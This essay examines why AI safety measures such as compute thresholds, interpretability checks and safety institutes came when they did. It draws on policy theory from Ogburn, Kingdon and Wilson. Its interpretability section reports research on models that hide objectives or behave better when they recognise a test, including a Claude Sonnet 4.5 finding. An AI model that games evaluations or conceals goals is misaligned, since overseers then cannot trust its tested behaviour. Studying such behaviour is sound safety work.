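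Surgeons were slow to adopt masks even after they had a theory that explained why masks would help. In 1905 Alice Hamilton, a physician in Chicago, showed that surgeons expel streptococci when they talk or cough, and she too proposed masks. *Cloth Face Coverings for Use as Facemasks During the Coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2) Pandemic* dates the routine use of masks among surgical staff to about 1920, and even then their use was not universal. Gauze masks took more than twenty years to spread through the profession, although they were already available and cost almost nothing.

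Many AI safety measures resemble the mask. A form for reporting accidents or a rule about who may copy a model requires no new equipment, but it seems worth the trouble only to someone with a theory of what might go wrong. Old materials alone don't show that such a measure is overdue, because people may have lacked an explanation of the danger. They may keep resisting the measure for years after they have one.

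### Training-compute thresholds

A training-compute threshold is a rule that applies to any model whose training used more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind a computer performs in enormous numbers while a model learns. For the usual type of language model, a standard approximation is

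*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of pieces of text in its training data. A model with 100 billion values (10^11) that trains on 10 trillion pieces (10^13) therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 operations.

A rule based on a computation threshold works only if developers can count the computation they use, the count predicts a model's capability, and few enough developers exceed the threshold for officials to supervise them.

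Counting the computation used to train AI systems was possible by 2018 at the latest, when OpenAI published estimates for well-known systems in *AI and Compute*. Evidence linking computation to capability came in January 2020, in a paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reported that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as computation grows, roughly in proportion to *C*^(−0.05), so ten times the computation cuts the error by about 11%. This pattern held over many orders of magnitude, so a developer could predict a larger model's error before training it. The result did not let anyone predict which dangerous abilities would come with a lower error, and nobody has found a comparably neat law for those.

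Few companies could afford the largest training runs in 2020, so by this measure the proposal was ready that year. It was first adopted in October 2023, when a US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had reached that figure. The lag of under four years was short by historical standards, although the politics behind the order also mattered. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act contained no compute threshold, though it was published in April 2021, more than a year after Kaplan's paper.

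Lawmakers could have defined frontier models by their capabilities instead of their training compute. A July 2023 paper on regulation by Markus Anderljung and others, described in Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026), defined them by their dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. These definitions come closer to what people are worried about, but a regulator can apply them only after testing a finished model, whereas a company can calculate its training compute before training starts. Rijo adds that compute is easy to count and hard to fake, though in practice regulators rely heavily on developers' own figures.

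By late 2026 the thresholds had spread and diverged. The EU's final Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and guidelines of July 2025 give developers two weeks to notify the Commission after crossing that threshold. California's act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York then adopted California's figure, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that Illinois did too. Federal policy moved away from compute thresholds. A voluntary scheme created by the Trump administration lets the director of the National Security Agency choose the models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would license only companies above certain levels of revenue and AI spending,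 according to the newsletter writer thezvi's summary in *AI #179 Part 2*.

| Rule | Line | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 operations | Rescinded |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 and $500 million in revenue | Amended version signed in March 2026 |
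| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Signed in July 2026; adds yearly independent audits for large developers |
| Trump administration order | No figure | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Revenue and AI spending, for the full licensing scheme | Bill |

Crawford's gates stay open after an invention passes through them, but a compute threshold depends on few developers exceeding it, and that condition lapses as training runs grow. Rijo cites the research group Epoch AI's count of 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, at or above 10^25 operations by June 2025. The first was GPT-4, in March 2023. In November 2026 the leading models used around 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That is a hundredfold increase in less than four years, or slightly more than threefold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of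 the leader's computation will cross any fixed threshold about two years after the leader does. Mondaq reports projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

This growth is behind the latest dispute. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25. He said it would burden smaller developers with rules meant for the most advanced systems, and that richer companies could bear the cost more easily. His point about scale is fair, since the proposed threshold is about a hundred times below the leading models. But a model doesn't become safer because someone else has trained a larger one, so the low threshold is a mistake only if models between 10^25 and 10^27 are harmless.

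The link between training compute and capability has also weakened. Companies now improve models substantially after the main training run, and they let models use more computation for each answer. Better methods achieve the same capability with less training. California's definition partly addresses this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 recommended considering factors besides size, including risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint" (quoted in Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*).

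Fixed thresholds go out of date, so legislators could let an agency adjust them as the technology changes. An early draft of SB 53 would have allowed California's attorney general to adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The legislature removed that power, and the state's Department of Technology instead recommends updates every year, as the Governor of California (2025) announced on signing the act. Opponents don't trust officials with this discretion. The first critic of the FRONTIER Act whom thezvi came across complained that the regulator could change its thresholds.

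In November 2026 a panel that Newsom had convened recommended making developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. The recommendations have no legal force, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes. Measuring this computing is also an unsolved problem. A company can count the operations in one training run fairly easily, but it's much harder to say which of the millions of tasks its AI systems perform in a day amount to developing AI.

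### Interpretability as a safety check

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is computing, and why, from the calculations inside it. As a safety proposal, it means that developers would inspect a model's internal workings for signs of deception or hidden goals before release, as well as testing its behaviour, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. But Jackson notes that even Anthropic's chief executive has admitted that his company does not fully understand how its own system works.

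Inspecting models for hidden plans requires models capable enough that they might have them, and tools that work on those models. Early neural networks had no such plans to find. By 2023 some models were capable enough to make hidden plans a serious question, but the tools still worked only on much smaller models.

The main obstacle was that single artificial neurons rarely mean anything by themselves. The same neuron may respond to Korean text, legal citations and computer code. One remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. If **x** is the activity at one point in the model, the autoencoder computes a list of features **f** and uses it to build a reconstruction **x̂**. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

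‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to identify what it represents. They cannot see anything the reconstruction misses, which is a serious limitation if they are looking for something a model might conceal.

In October 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Adly Templeton and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how features combine to produce particular answers in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They considered the explanations satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they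 tried.

Results from March 2025 conflict on whether interpretability tools help to catch a dangerous model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth had no access to the model's internals or its training data. This is encouraging, but the successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the experiment doesn't show that they needed interpretability. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler classifiers at detecting harmful requests, and said that they would give the method lower priority. The simpler classifiers also read the model's internal activity, so the result counts against sparse autoencoders more than against interpretability as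 a whole.

Anthropic nevertheless used inspection before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. For the model's system card, its researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, which suggests that ordinary testing had made it look somewhat better behaved than it was. This was modest adoption, since the company used the method as additional evidence and was examining its own product. Earlier that year its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set 2027 as the target for tools that could reliably detect most problems in a model.

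Binding rules have not required developers to inspect a model's internals. National Law Review lists six main duties under California's act, and none of them requires such an inspection. The act does require developers to report when a model uses deceptive techniques against them to get around safety controls, but a company without reliable tools for detecting deception can report only what it happens to notice.

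Progress in interpretability has depended on funding as well as technology. The mathematics of sparse coding goes back at least to 1996, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it to explain how the brain's visual system might represent images. No one could try the method on large language models until those models existed, but after that, progress depended on how many people worked on it and how much computing power they had. Two or three more years of well-funded work might have produced better tools sooner. For a proposal like this, *r* depends partly on earlier funding decisions, and a company that complains that the tools aren't ready may be one that could have paid for them.

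### Fitting the prerequisites to the date

A sceptic can object that this account explains too much. Thousands of things are new in any decade, so one can always find something that was missing shortly before an invention appeared and call it the prerequisite. Crawford's own examples show how easily the date when an invention became possible can be revised. He wondered why navies did not use flags for detailed messages until the late 1700s, then learned that ships needed telescopes to read them. After several such revisions, he could not immediately think of any gap that his model failed to explain. He counted this in the model's favour, but if every remaining delay can be attributed to low effort, a small market or bad luck, the model would be hard to contradict whether or not it was true.

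The surgical mask has the same problem. Mikulicz's gauze mask of 1897 came thirty years late if its prerequisite was the germ theory behind Joseph Lister's antiseptic surgery of 1867. If the prerequisite was Flügge's theory of droplets, which *The history and value of face masks* dates to 1897, the mask appeared in the same year. Mikulicz's mask may also not have been the first protective covering against infection, since the University of Hong Kong's *A Tale of Two Covers* says that many doctors had begun using devices like Jeffreys's respirator after the arrival of germ theory.

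The date of a machine's invention also depends on how the invention is defined. An essay in Asterisk about a chart of more than 1,550 linked technologies uses the light-emitting diode as an example. A Soviet scientist had a working one in 1927, two American companies reinvented it in 1962, and the first practical displays came in 1968. Someone who wants to show that an invention came promptly can choose whichever date suits the argument. Gwern writes in *Timing Technology* that a success overshadows the many people who tried the same thing earlier and were unlucky, so the best moment becomes obvious only after it has passed.

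Potter's study is open to this objection because Claude learned its history from books that already explained inventions by what came just before them, and it may repeat those explanations as if they were independent estimates. The results also depend heavily on which of Potter's two dates one measures from.

The objection only partly succeeds, because some gaps are hard to explain. Glass-blowing is about 2,000 years old, and water clocks, which work on a similar principle, are older. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting of 1338. If people could always find a convenient prerequisite, somebody would presumably have found one for the hourglass.

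Some claims that an invention had to wait for a technology are better supported than others. The Roots of Progress offers the electronic computer as a well-supported example. Before ENIAC, the first fully electronic computer, engineers had strong reasons to want fast calculation and had built several slower machines that worked. Because it used vacuum tubes, ENIAC multiplied more than 2,000 times faster than an IBM machine that used mechanical relays. The essay's author, Jason Crawford, concludes that nobody could have built a practical computer before the vacuum tube amplifier was invented in 1907. But ENIAC was not finished until 1945, and the need for vacuum tubes doesn't explain the 38 years in between. Crawford is unsure whether engineers were waiting for more reliable tubes or only for the idea.

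Claims that something could have come much earlier need at least as much care. Crawford once described the first forerunner of the bicycle as made of wood and iron, which would mean people could have built it thousands of years earlier. A reader pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, a much newer technology that may have been essential.

Interpretability meets the standard fairly well. Capable people have tried to use it on large models and published their failures, and the share of prompts they can explain gives a rough measure of how much work remains. The compute threshold meets the standard less well. Nobody appears to have tried to set one before 2020 and failed for lack of evidence, so the claim that it had to wait until then rests on reasoning about what lawmakers would have needed. The claim is reasonable, but a cautious government might have chosen a number in 2018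 and corrected it later.

The best way to test whether a proposal has to wait for technology is to write down its prerequisites before the outcome is known. Fist, Khan and colleagues did this in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) for proposals to slow the automation of AI research if it becomes dangerous. They argued that governments would first need to agree on thresholds for when the danger is severe, and that rivals who distrust one another would need technology to verify compliance. They wrote that their preferred approach would be impossible to carry out without preparation. If two such rivals make a slowdown agreement work without the verification technology, it was not a prerequisite. If the technology arrives and governments still do nothing, its absence was not the only obstacle.

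## How a problem gets onto the agenda

Governments sometimes do nothing about a risk even when the technology for a safety measure exists. Officials may not see a problem, may have no remedy ready, or may lack the votes to pass one. Two social science theories describe how governments come to act. William Ogburn's theory of cultural lag holds that institutions adapt to a technology some time after it has disrupted them. John Kingdon's multiple streams model holds that governments act in bursts, when somebody links a problem to a solution at a politically favourable moment. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a useful test of both theories because the events that followed have exact dates and a political scientist had already studied the American policy agenda in the years before it.

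### Cultural lag

Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He distinguished material culture, such as machines and factories, from the laws and customs people use to adapt to it. A lag begins when two parts of a culture no longer fit together because one has changed sooner or faster than the other.

One of Ogburn's main examples was industrial accidents. Under the old American law, an injured worker had to sue the employer and prove negligence, which was workable in a small shop with hand tools. By about 1870 machinery was injuring many people, but most states did not pass laws guaranteeing compensation until after 1910. Ogburn counted the decades in between as a lag.

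The theory predicts that the technology comes first, then the strain, then the adjustment, and that institutions should fall further behind when the technology changes faster. It doesn't predict how long it will take for the adjustment to come. Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884, about 25 years before most American states, although its factories used similar machines. The theory is also awkward to apply to AI, because Ogburn required evidence that the technology and the institutions had once fitted each other, and it is hard to say which law ever fitted large language models.

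### Three streams and a window

Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington in the late 1970s about health and transport policy, and published his model in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He found that in government, the solution often came before the problem. Supporters of urban public transport, for instance, offered it first as a remedy for congestion, then for pollution, and later for the energy shortage.

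Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, describes the model as three partly independent streams of activity:

- In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a thing the government should fix. Statistics may persuade them, or the results of existing programmes, or a focusing event, which is a sudden event that draws attention to the problem.
- In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions, usually out of public view, and drop those that look unworkable or that politicians would find unacceptable.
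- The politics stream consists of the public mood, the activity of interest groups and the question of who holds office.

A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that works to bring together a recognized problem, a proposed solution and favorable political conditions. The short period when this is possible is called a policy window.

The model therefore makes a claim about preparation, which a little arithmetic illustrates. Let *h* again be the chance of adoption in a given year. If the streams really are independent, then

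*h* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

where the factors are the chances that officials recognise the problem that year, that a workable solution is available, and that the politics are favourable. Suppose these are 20%, 50% and 20%. Then *h* is 2%, and the average wait is 50 years. If advocates keep a finished draft ready at all times, the second factor becomes 100% and the wait falls to 25 years. The percentages are invented, but the arithmetic shows why it can make sense to draft measures that nobody currently wants. Chatham House (2026), a British institute for international affairs, gives advice of this kind. It recommends preparing technical tools such as model shutdown protocols, diplomatic back-channels and ways of explaining an AI crisis to the public.

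### Do the theories exclude anything?

Both theories are easy to fit to events afterwards. An analyst can count any delay before an institution adapts as lag, even if the institution still hasn't adapted. An analyst can also infer that the streams joined because a government acted, or that one was missing because it didn't.

*AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) applied Kingdon's model to national AI strategies in the Gulf and reported that the problem and policy streams converged in Saudi Arabia and aligned in Oman. But a government that has published a strategy has, almost by definition, matched a problem with a policy. Learning whether the alignment mattered would require a comparison with governments that had the same problem and the same solution available but did nothing.

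Schiff's study has the opposite problem, since much of what he wanted to explain was inaction. He suggests that the missing measures may have been technically unworkable or at odds with American values, or that agencies may have kept to their usual instruments. Advocates may also have lacked skill, nobody may have managed to join the streams, or the balance of interests may have been unfavourable. He fairly presents these as possibilities that need more research. But a theory that allows so many explanations for failure could easily have explained success too.

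The theories do rule out some outcomes. Ogburn's theory has strain come before regulation, so a government that regulated a technology before it caused any strain would contradict it. The American reporting threshold of 2023, which no publicly known model had reached, is close to a counterexample. Kingdon's model would be undermined if governments acted steadily whether or not anything had drawn attention to the problem, or if they mostly invented their measures after a policy window had opened.

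### The American agenda before ChatGPT

Schiff analysed 63 AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government had collected on AI.gov, about 2,300 pages in total. He coded more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions and events they mentioned. He called a topic "traditional" if it concerned economic growth, technical progress or competition between countries, and "transformative" if it concerned social and ethical harm.

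Nearly 96% of the focusing events in the documents were traditional. Only 10 documents mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster, although by 2020 the press had covered fatal crashes of self-driving cars and wrongful arrests based on facial recognition. Warnings from well-known people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk rarely appeared. The most common problem in the documents was the risk of missing out on AI's benefits.

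Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents, almost as many as mentioned innovation (59), but it was the most frequent theme in only 12, compared with 40 for innovation. Schiff found that officials tended to raise it in introductions and mission statements and drop it when they reached specific measures. Part of the reason may have been that the technical work wasn't ready. In 2019 the Commerce Department reported wide agreement that AI standards should cover ethical questions, but said it wasn't clear how they should do so, or whether the science was good enough yet.

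These results come from one reader's coding and cover only the executive branch, not Congress. The categories also involve judgement. Schiff classed safety and privacy as "hybrid" because officials often discussed them as ways to get people to trust and buy AI. Even so, changing a few disputed codes would not close the gap between 96% and 4%.

In his second study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) examined who gets legislators to pay attention. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 articles in the *New York Times*. He sorted the tweets and articles by theme using keyword lists, then tested whether one group's attention predicted another's.

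| When the public tweeted much more than usual about | Congress tweeted more about it by | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22% | Unlikely (*p* = 0.003) |
| AI and innovation | 20% | Unlikely (*p* = 0.015) |
| AI and ethics | 13% | Quite possibly (*p* = 0.149) |
| AI and international competition | 4% | Very easily (*p* = 0.733) |

"Much more than usual" means one standard deviation. Tweets from Congress had almost no effect on the public's, since a similar rise in them went with only 2% more tweets from the public. Schiff concluded that the public leads Congress on AI in general but has no special influence when it raises ethical concerns.

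The conclusion about ethics is weaker than it sounds. Members of Congress sent only about two tweets a week on the subject, so the study could easily have missed a real effect, and its best estimate was 13%, not zero. People who use an #AI hashtag are also unlikely to be typical of the public. The model left out focusing events, which may have prompted both groups to tweet in the same week. Over three years, ethics grew from almost none of what Congress tweeted about AI to about half, while its share of the public's tweets rose only from about 5–6% to 8%. This suggests that a large public movement probably didn't bring the subject to legislators' attention.

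### Eleven months from ChatGPT to Bletchley

Birkland's stricter definition, which Schiff cites, describes a focusing event as sudden, uncommon, usually harmful and confined to one place. ChatGPT was available across much of the world and did little immediate harm, but it did get attention. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that within four months of its release 58% of American adults had heard of it, and an open letter had called for a pause in training more powerful systems. Earlier scandals had done real damage, but federal documents barely mentioned them. ChatGPT, which people could try for themselves, did more to put AI risk on the agenda than those scandals had.

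On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. In Kingdon's terms, the statement belongs wholly to the problem stream because it proposed no measure that anyone could adopt. This probably made it easier for people who favoured different remedies to sign.

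Governments introduced measures over the following months. In July, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing of their models before release. Kraus reports that a former White House adviser said the G7 countries based their own code of conduct for AI developers largely on these commitments. In *Governance fix?*, Ulnicane counts the G7 process among the first international initiatives specifically on generative AI, along with the British summit and reports from the OECD.

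The American and British governments took four steps on AI safety within four days. On 30 October President Biden signed the executive order that required reports on the largest training runs. On 1 November the British government opened an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging potentially catastrophic risks. The same day the United States announced a safety institute within its national standards agency. Britain launched its own institute on 2 November.

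Earlier in the year the government had announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the British institute. This order matters for the theory because ministers had money and a small team before they had settled on an institution, so they could turn the taskforce into an institute within months. Japan, Canada and South Korea then announced institutes of their own, and by the autumn of 2024 an international network also included Australia, France and the European Union. No country had such an institute before ChatGPT was released, but within two years most of the G7 had one or had promised one.

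### One event, several problems

Governments saw different problems in the same product launch. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) analysed how ideas influence policy and found that Britain changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis, described as a threat to humanity. The dates fit this account. In March 2023 a government white paper promised a "pro-innovation" approach with no new regulator, and eight months later Britain hosted a summit on catastrophic risk. But the change was smaller than the language suggested, because the government added a laboratory without regulatory powers and otherwise kept its earlier policy. In an earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, Cheung (2024) worried that talk of extinction drew attention away from more ordinary harms, such as the effects on journalism and film.

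Different concerns were prominent in the European Union. Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) combined automated text analysis with close reading of EU policy documents and media articles in *Post-GPT Policy* to follow how talk of risk changed around the release of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. They report an emphasis on cybersecurity, the unequal distribution of computing power between regions, education in AI, and risks that arise at scale. Extinction isn't among their main findings. The EU already had a draft law when ChatGPT appeared, and a government with a bill in progress may be inclined to describe new risks in the bill's terms.

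*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examined speeches, press releases and national strategies from across Africa and found close attention to AI's opportunities but comparatively little to its safety. Most of these countries use frontier models without producing any, and many have more pressing development problems. They provide some of the contrast that the Gulf study lacked, because their governments could see the same chatbots and read the same warnings but mostly took up other questions. This suggests that a focusing event opens a policy window only where somebody is ready to use it.

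The people most likely to be ready when a problem gains attention are those with the most money. In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) used Kingdon's model to examine how the largest technology companies influence policy. They treated the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event that concentrated power in those companies' hands. A poster by Khanal and colleagues about the same research describes the mechanisms. In the problem stream, companies hire leading researchers, fund academic work and sponsor journalism. In the policy stream, they own the digital infrastructure, so their solutions are cheap for governments to adopt. They also finance politicians and lobbyists, and staff move between companies and government. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh conclude that the streams are no longer independent.

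If so, the arithmetic above needs changing, because a company that could bring about all three conditions would not have to wait for them to coincide. Measures it liked would pass quickly, and others might never pass. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's public language, contains one small sign of influence over how people describe the problem. The company's use of "safety" vocabulary rose five-fold in 2023–2024, and the word, which had once referred to technical benchmarks, increasingly appeared beside terms such as "risk" and "committee".

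The argument shows that companies have means of influence, not that they decided a particular outcome. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh themselves call the all-powerful entrepreneur an ideal type. According to a feature from the National University of Singapore (NUS), Taeihagh and his colleagues had expected more clashes between companies and governments than they found. Fewer clashes could mean that the companies had captured the governments or that both wanted the same thing.

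### How the window closed

Kingdon gave several reasons why windows close. Officials may believe they have dealt with the problem, the event that opened the window may fade, or the people in office may change. For example, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, simply by signing another order. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports on large training runs routine, but had not finished it by then.

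The international retreat followed within weeks. In February, Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement from a summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". Britain then renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the institute dropped its work on bias. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Kraus notes that the G7's main statement on AI that summer does not contain the word "safety".

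Trump's election can't be the whole explanation, because some governments had turned away from regulation before it. In 2022 France had proposed that the AI Act should cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. By late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in arguing that developers of such models should regulate themselves. Kraus connects the change to Mistral, a French AI company that had raised €105 million that June and whose co-founders included a former minister. ChatGPT had created an opportunity for regulation by alarming the public, but it also strengthened the interests that would help to end it, by showing investors and finance ministries how much money there was in AI.

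Public opinion doesn't seem to have been enough to move AI regulation up the agenda. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026), a report from an advocacy group that favours regulation, refers to years of polls in which the public overwhelmingly agrees that governments must regulate AI. But people can tell pollsters they want regulation without basing their vote on it, and Kingdon's politics stream depends on what politicians think will lose them their seats.

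There may also have been more than one window. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which American state laws on AI rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. California enacted its frontier-model law in September 2025, during the retreat that Kraus describes. An analyst could reasonably treat each legislature as having its own window, since each has its own politics, but the more windows the analyst allows, the less useful Kingdon's model is for predicting when anything will happen.

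### Which measures existed in writing beforehand

If Kingdon is right, most of the measures that governments adopted in 2023 and 2024 should have been proposed before November 2022. Two earlier papers help to check this. In April 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and 58 co-authors published a list of ways for AI developers to support claims about their systems. The list included outside audits, "red team" exercises in which people try to make a system misbehave, and precise measurement of the computing power used in a project. In August 2021 Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure and monitor what AI systems can do.

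| Measure | Adopted | Already in writing | Worked out in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of models, as a voluntary pledge | July 2023 | Red team exercises and audits (2020) | The list of pledges and who would sign |
| Reports on large US training runs | October 2023 | Measuring a project's computing (2020) | The legal duty and the figure of 10^26 |
| State safety institutes | November 2023 | Good's association (1970); government monitoring (2021) | Staff, powers and access to models |
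| International safety summits | November 2023 | No close precursor among these proposals | Nearly everything |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2024 | France's proposal (2022) | The figure of 10^25 and the duties attached to it |

Officials had eleven months to act. They took most of their ideas from earlier discussions among specialists, but most of the specifications were new, and officials had to supply the numbers, the legal powers and the organisations. This partly supports Kingdon. There are also some signs of policy entrepreneurs at work. Whittlestone, for example, went on to lead AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Before the summit, the think tank argued for governing how companies develop and first release their models, because it may be impossible to predict every risk of later use.

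But the table is biased, because it starts from measures that governments adopted and works backwards, and because the 2020 paper listed so many mechanisms that some later measure was likely to match one of them. A proper test would start with every proposal written down by November 2022 and count what share was adopted. Nobody seems to have done this. It would probably show that most of these proposals failed too, which would mean that preparation helps but is far from enough.

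Drafting a measure early did not make it last either. In December 2020 the US government told its agencies to list the AI systems they use, and a 2024 memorandum also required them to notify people affected by those systems and let them opt out. Both protections had already appeared in the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. Gaikwad and colleagues report that a rewrite in April 2025 kept the lists but dropped notice and opt-out. Congress had written the lists into a statute, which a president can't revoke. But the 2025 memorandum also kept appeals and human oversight from the 2024 version, so legal form doesn't fully explain which measures survived.

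### Problems that find no audience

Some proposals had no chance in this window because hardly anyone in power could see the problem they were meant to solve. In 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, distinguished legible safety problems from illegible ones. A problem is *legible* if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would be unlikely to allow a system's release while it seemed unsolved. It is *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot, so that they would probably allow the release anyway.

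Whether a model will help someone make a weapon is a legible problem, because a tester can show a minister the model's answer. It is much harder to show a minister whether an AI system can reason soundly about philosophical questions, such as what people ought to value. The AI safety institutes of 2023 set out to measure the more legible dangers. No ministry would have been responsible for a proposal to delay advanced systems until philosophers had made progress on AI's philosophical reasoning.

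Dai concluded from this that if leaders will delay a release until the legible problems look solved, solving those problems brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Work on legible problems could therefore do little good, or even harm, so Dai thinks researchers should work on the illegible ones or make them legible to others. The argument depends heavily on leaders being willing to wait. If a company would release its system regardless, solving a legible problem makes the release safer without bringing it forward.

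Several readers replied that the point was already familiar. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, have long argued that work counts for less if somebody else would have done it anyway. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, had applied similar reasoning in a 2023 talk. He imagined a company close to building a transformative system and handling the risks as sensibly as it could, and asked what research done now would improve its plans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had also turned to public outreach, which tries to make a problem legible to more people.

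Dai answered that implicit reasoning can't persuade anyone who is working on the wrong problems. He has a point, since a talk that relied on the distinction without stating it would not count under Patinkin's central-message test. But the replies undermine Dai's complaint that nobody had thought to write the argument down in two or three decades. People had been acting on something close to it and may have seen no need to write it down.

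"Illegible", like "premature", can become another word for "neglected". Avoiding that requires checking whether officials can explain a problem before seeing whether they act on it. Legibility also depends on the audience, since a danger that is obvious to specialists may mean nothing to a minister. Much of the disagreement is about which problems will become obvious without help as AI systems improve. Researchers who expect most of them to become obvious can reasonably spend their time preparing solutions. Dai expects the philosophical problems to stay obscure. He also thinks it is risky for campaigners to warn only of a takeover by misaligned AI, because governments would see no further reason for caution if someone announced a convincing fix for that problem.

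## Who gains, who pays and who copies

Officials can recognise a danger and have a workable written remedy but still not adopt it for years, often because of who would have to pay for it. If a government requires AI companies to hire outside auditors, perhaps a dozen companies bear the cost, and each can estimate how much it will pay. Everyone else gets a slightly lower chance of disaster, and nobody can identify the people an audit saved.

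The American political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. He expected measures with concentrated costs and scattered benefits to be hard to pass, since the few who bear the costs have a strong reason to organise and the many who benefit have hardly any. Such measures do sometimes pass, as in 1966, when Congress provided for car safety standards after the campaigner Ralph Nader had turned the manufacturers' neglect into a scandal. Wilson thought that such laws usually need someone like Nader to act for people who have not organised themselves.

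### The cost of going first

A company can adopt a safety measure without waiting for a law, but then it has its rivals to worry about. Suppose the measure is worth *b* to the world and the company captures a share *s* of that. Carrying it out costs *c*, and the company loses a further *l* in business to rivals that do not adopt it. The company gains by adopting the measure alone only if

*sb* > *c* + *l*

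Let *b* be 100, *s* 5%, *c* 3 and *l* 10. The company would gain 5 and lose 13, so it declines. The world would be better off by about 97 if it adopted, since most of the business it lost would go to a rival. If the rivals adopt the measure too, *l* falls to zero, and the company gains 5 at a cost of 3. Every company would then be willing to adopt if it could count on the others. But if *c* is 8, no company gains by adopting even when all the others have, so adoption requires a law or some other outside pressure. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a company setting a good example can spread cheap measures but probably not expensive ones.

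Nobody has a good estimate of *l* for frontier developers. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, to allow six more weeks for security and other safety work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered this a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is half of it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei also wrote of "costly delays" in launching models.

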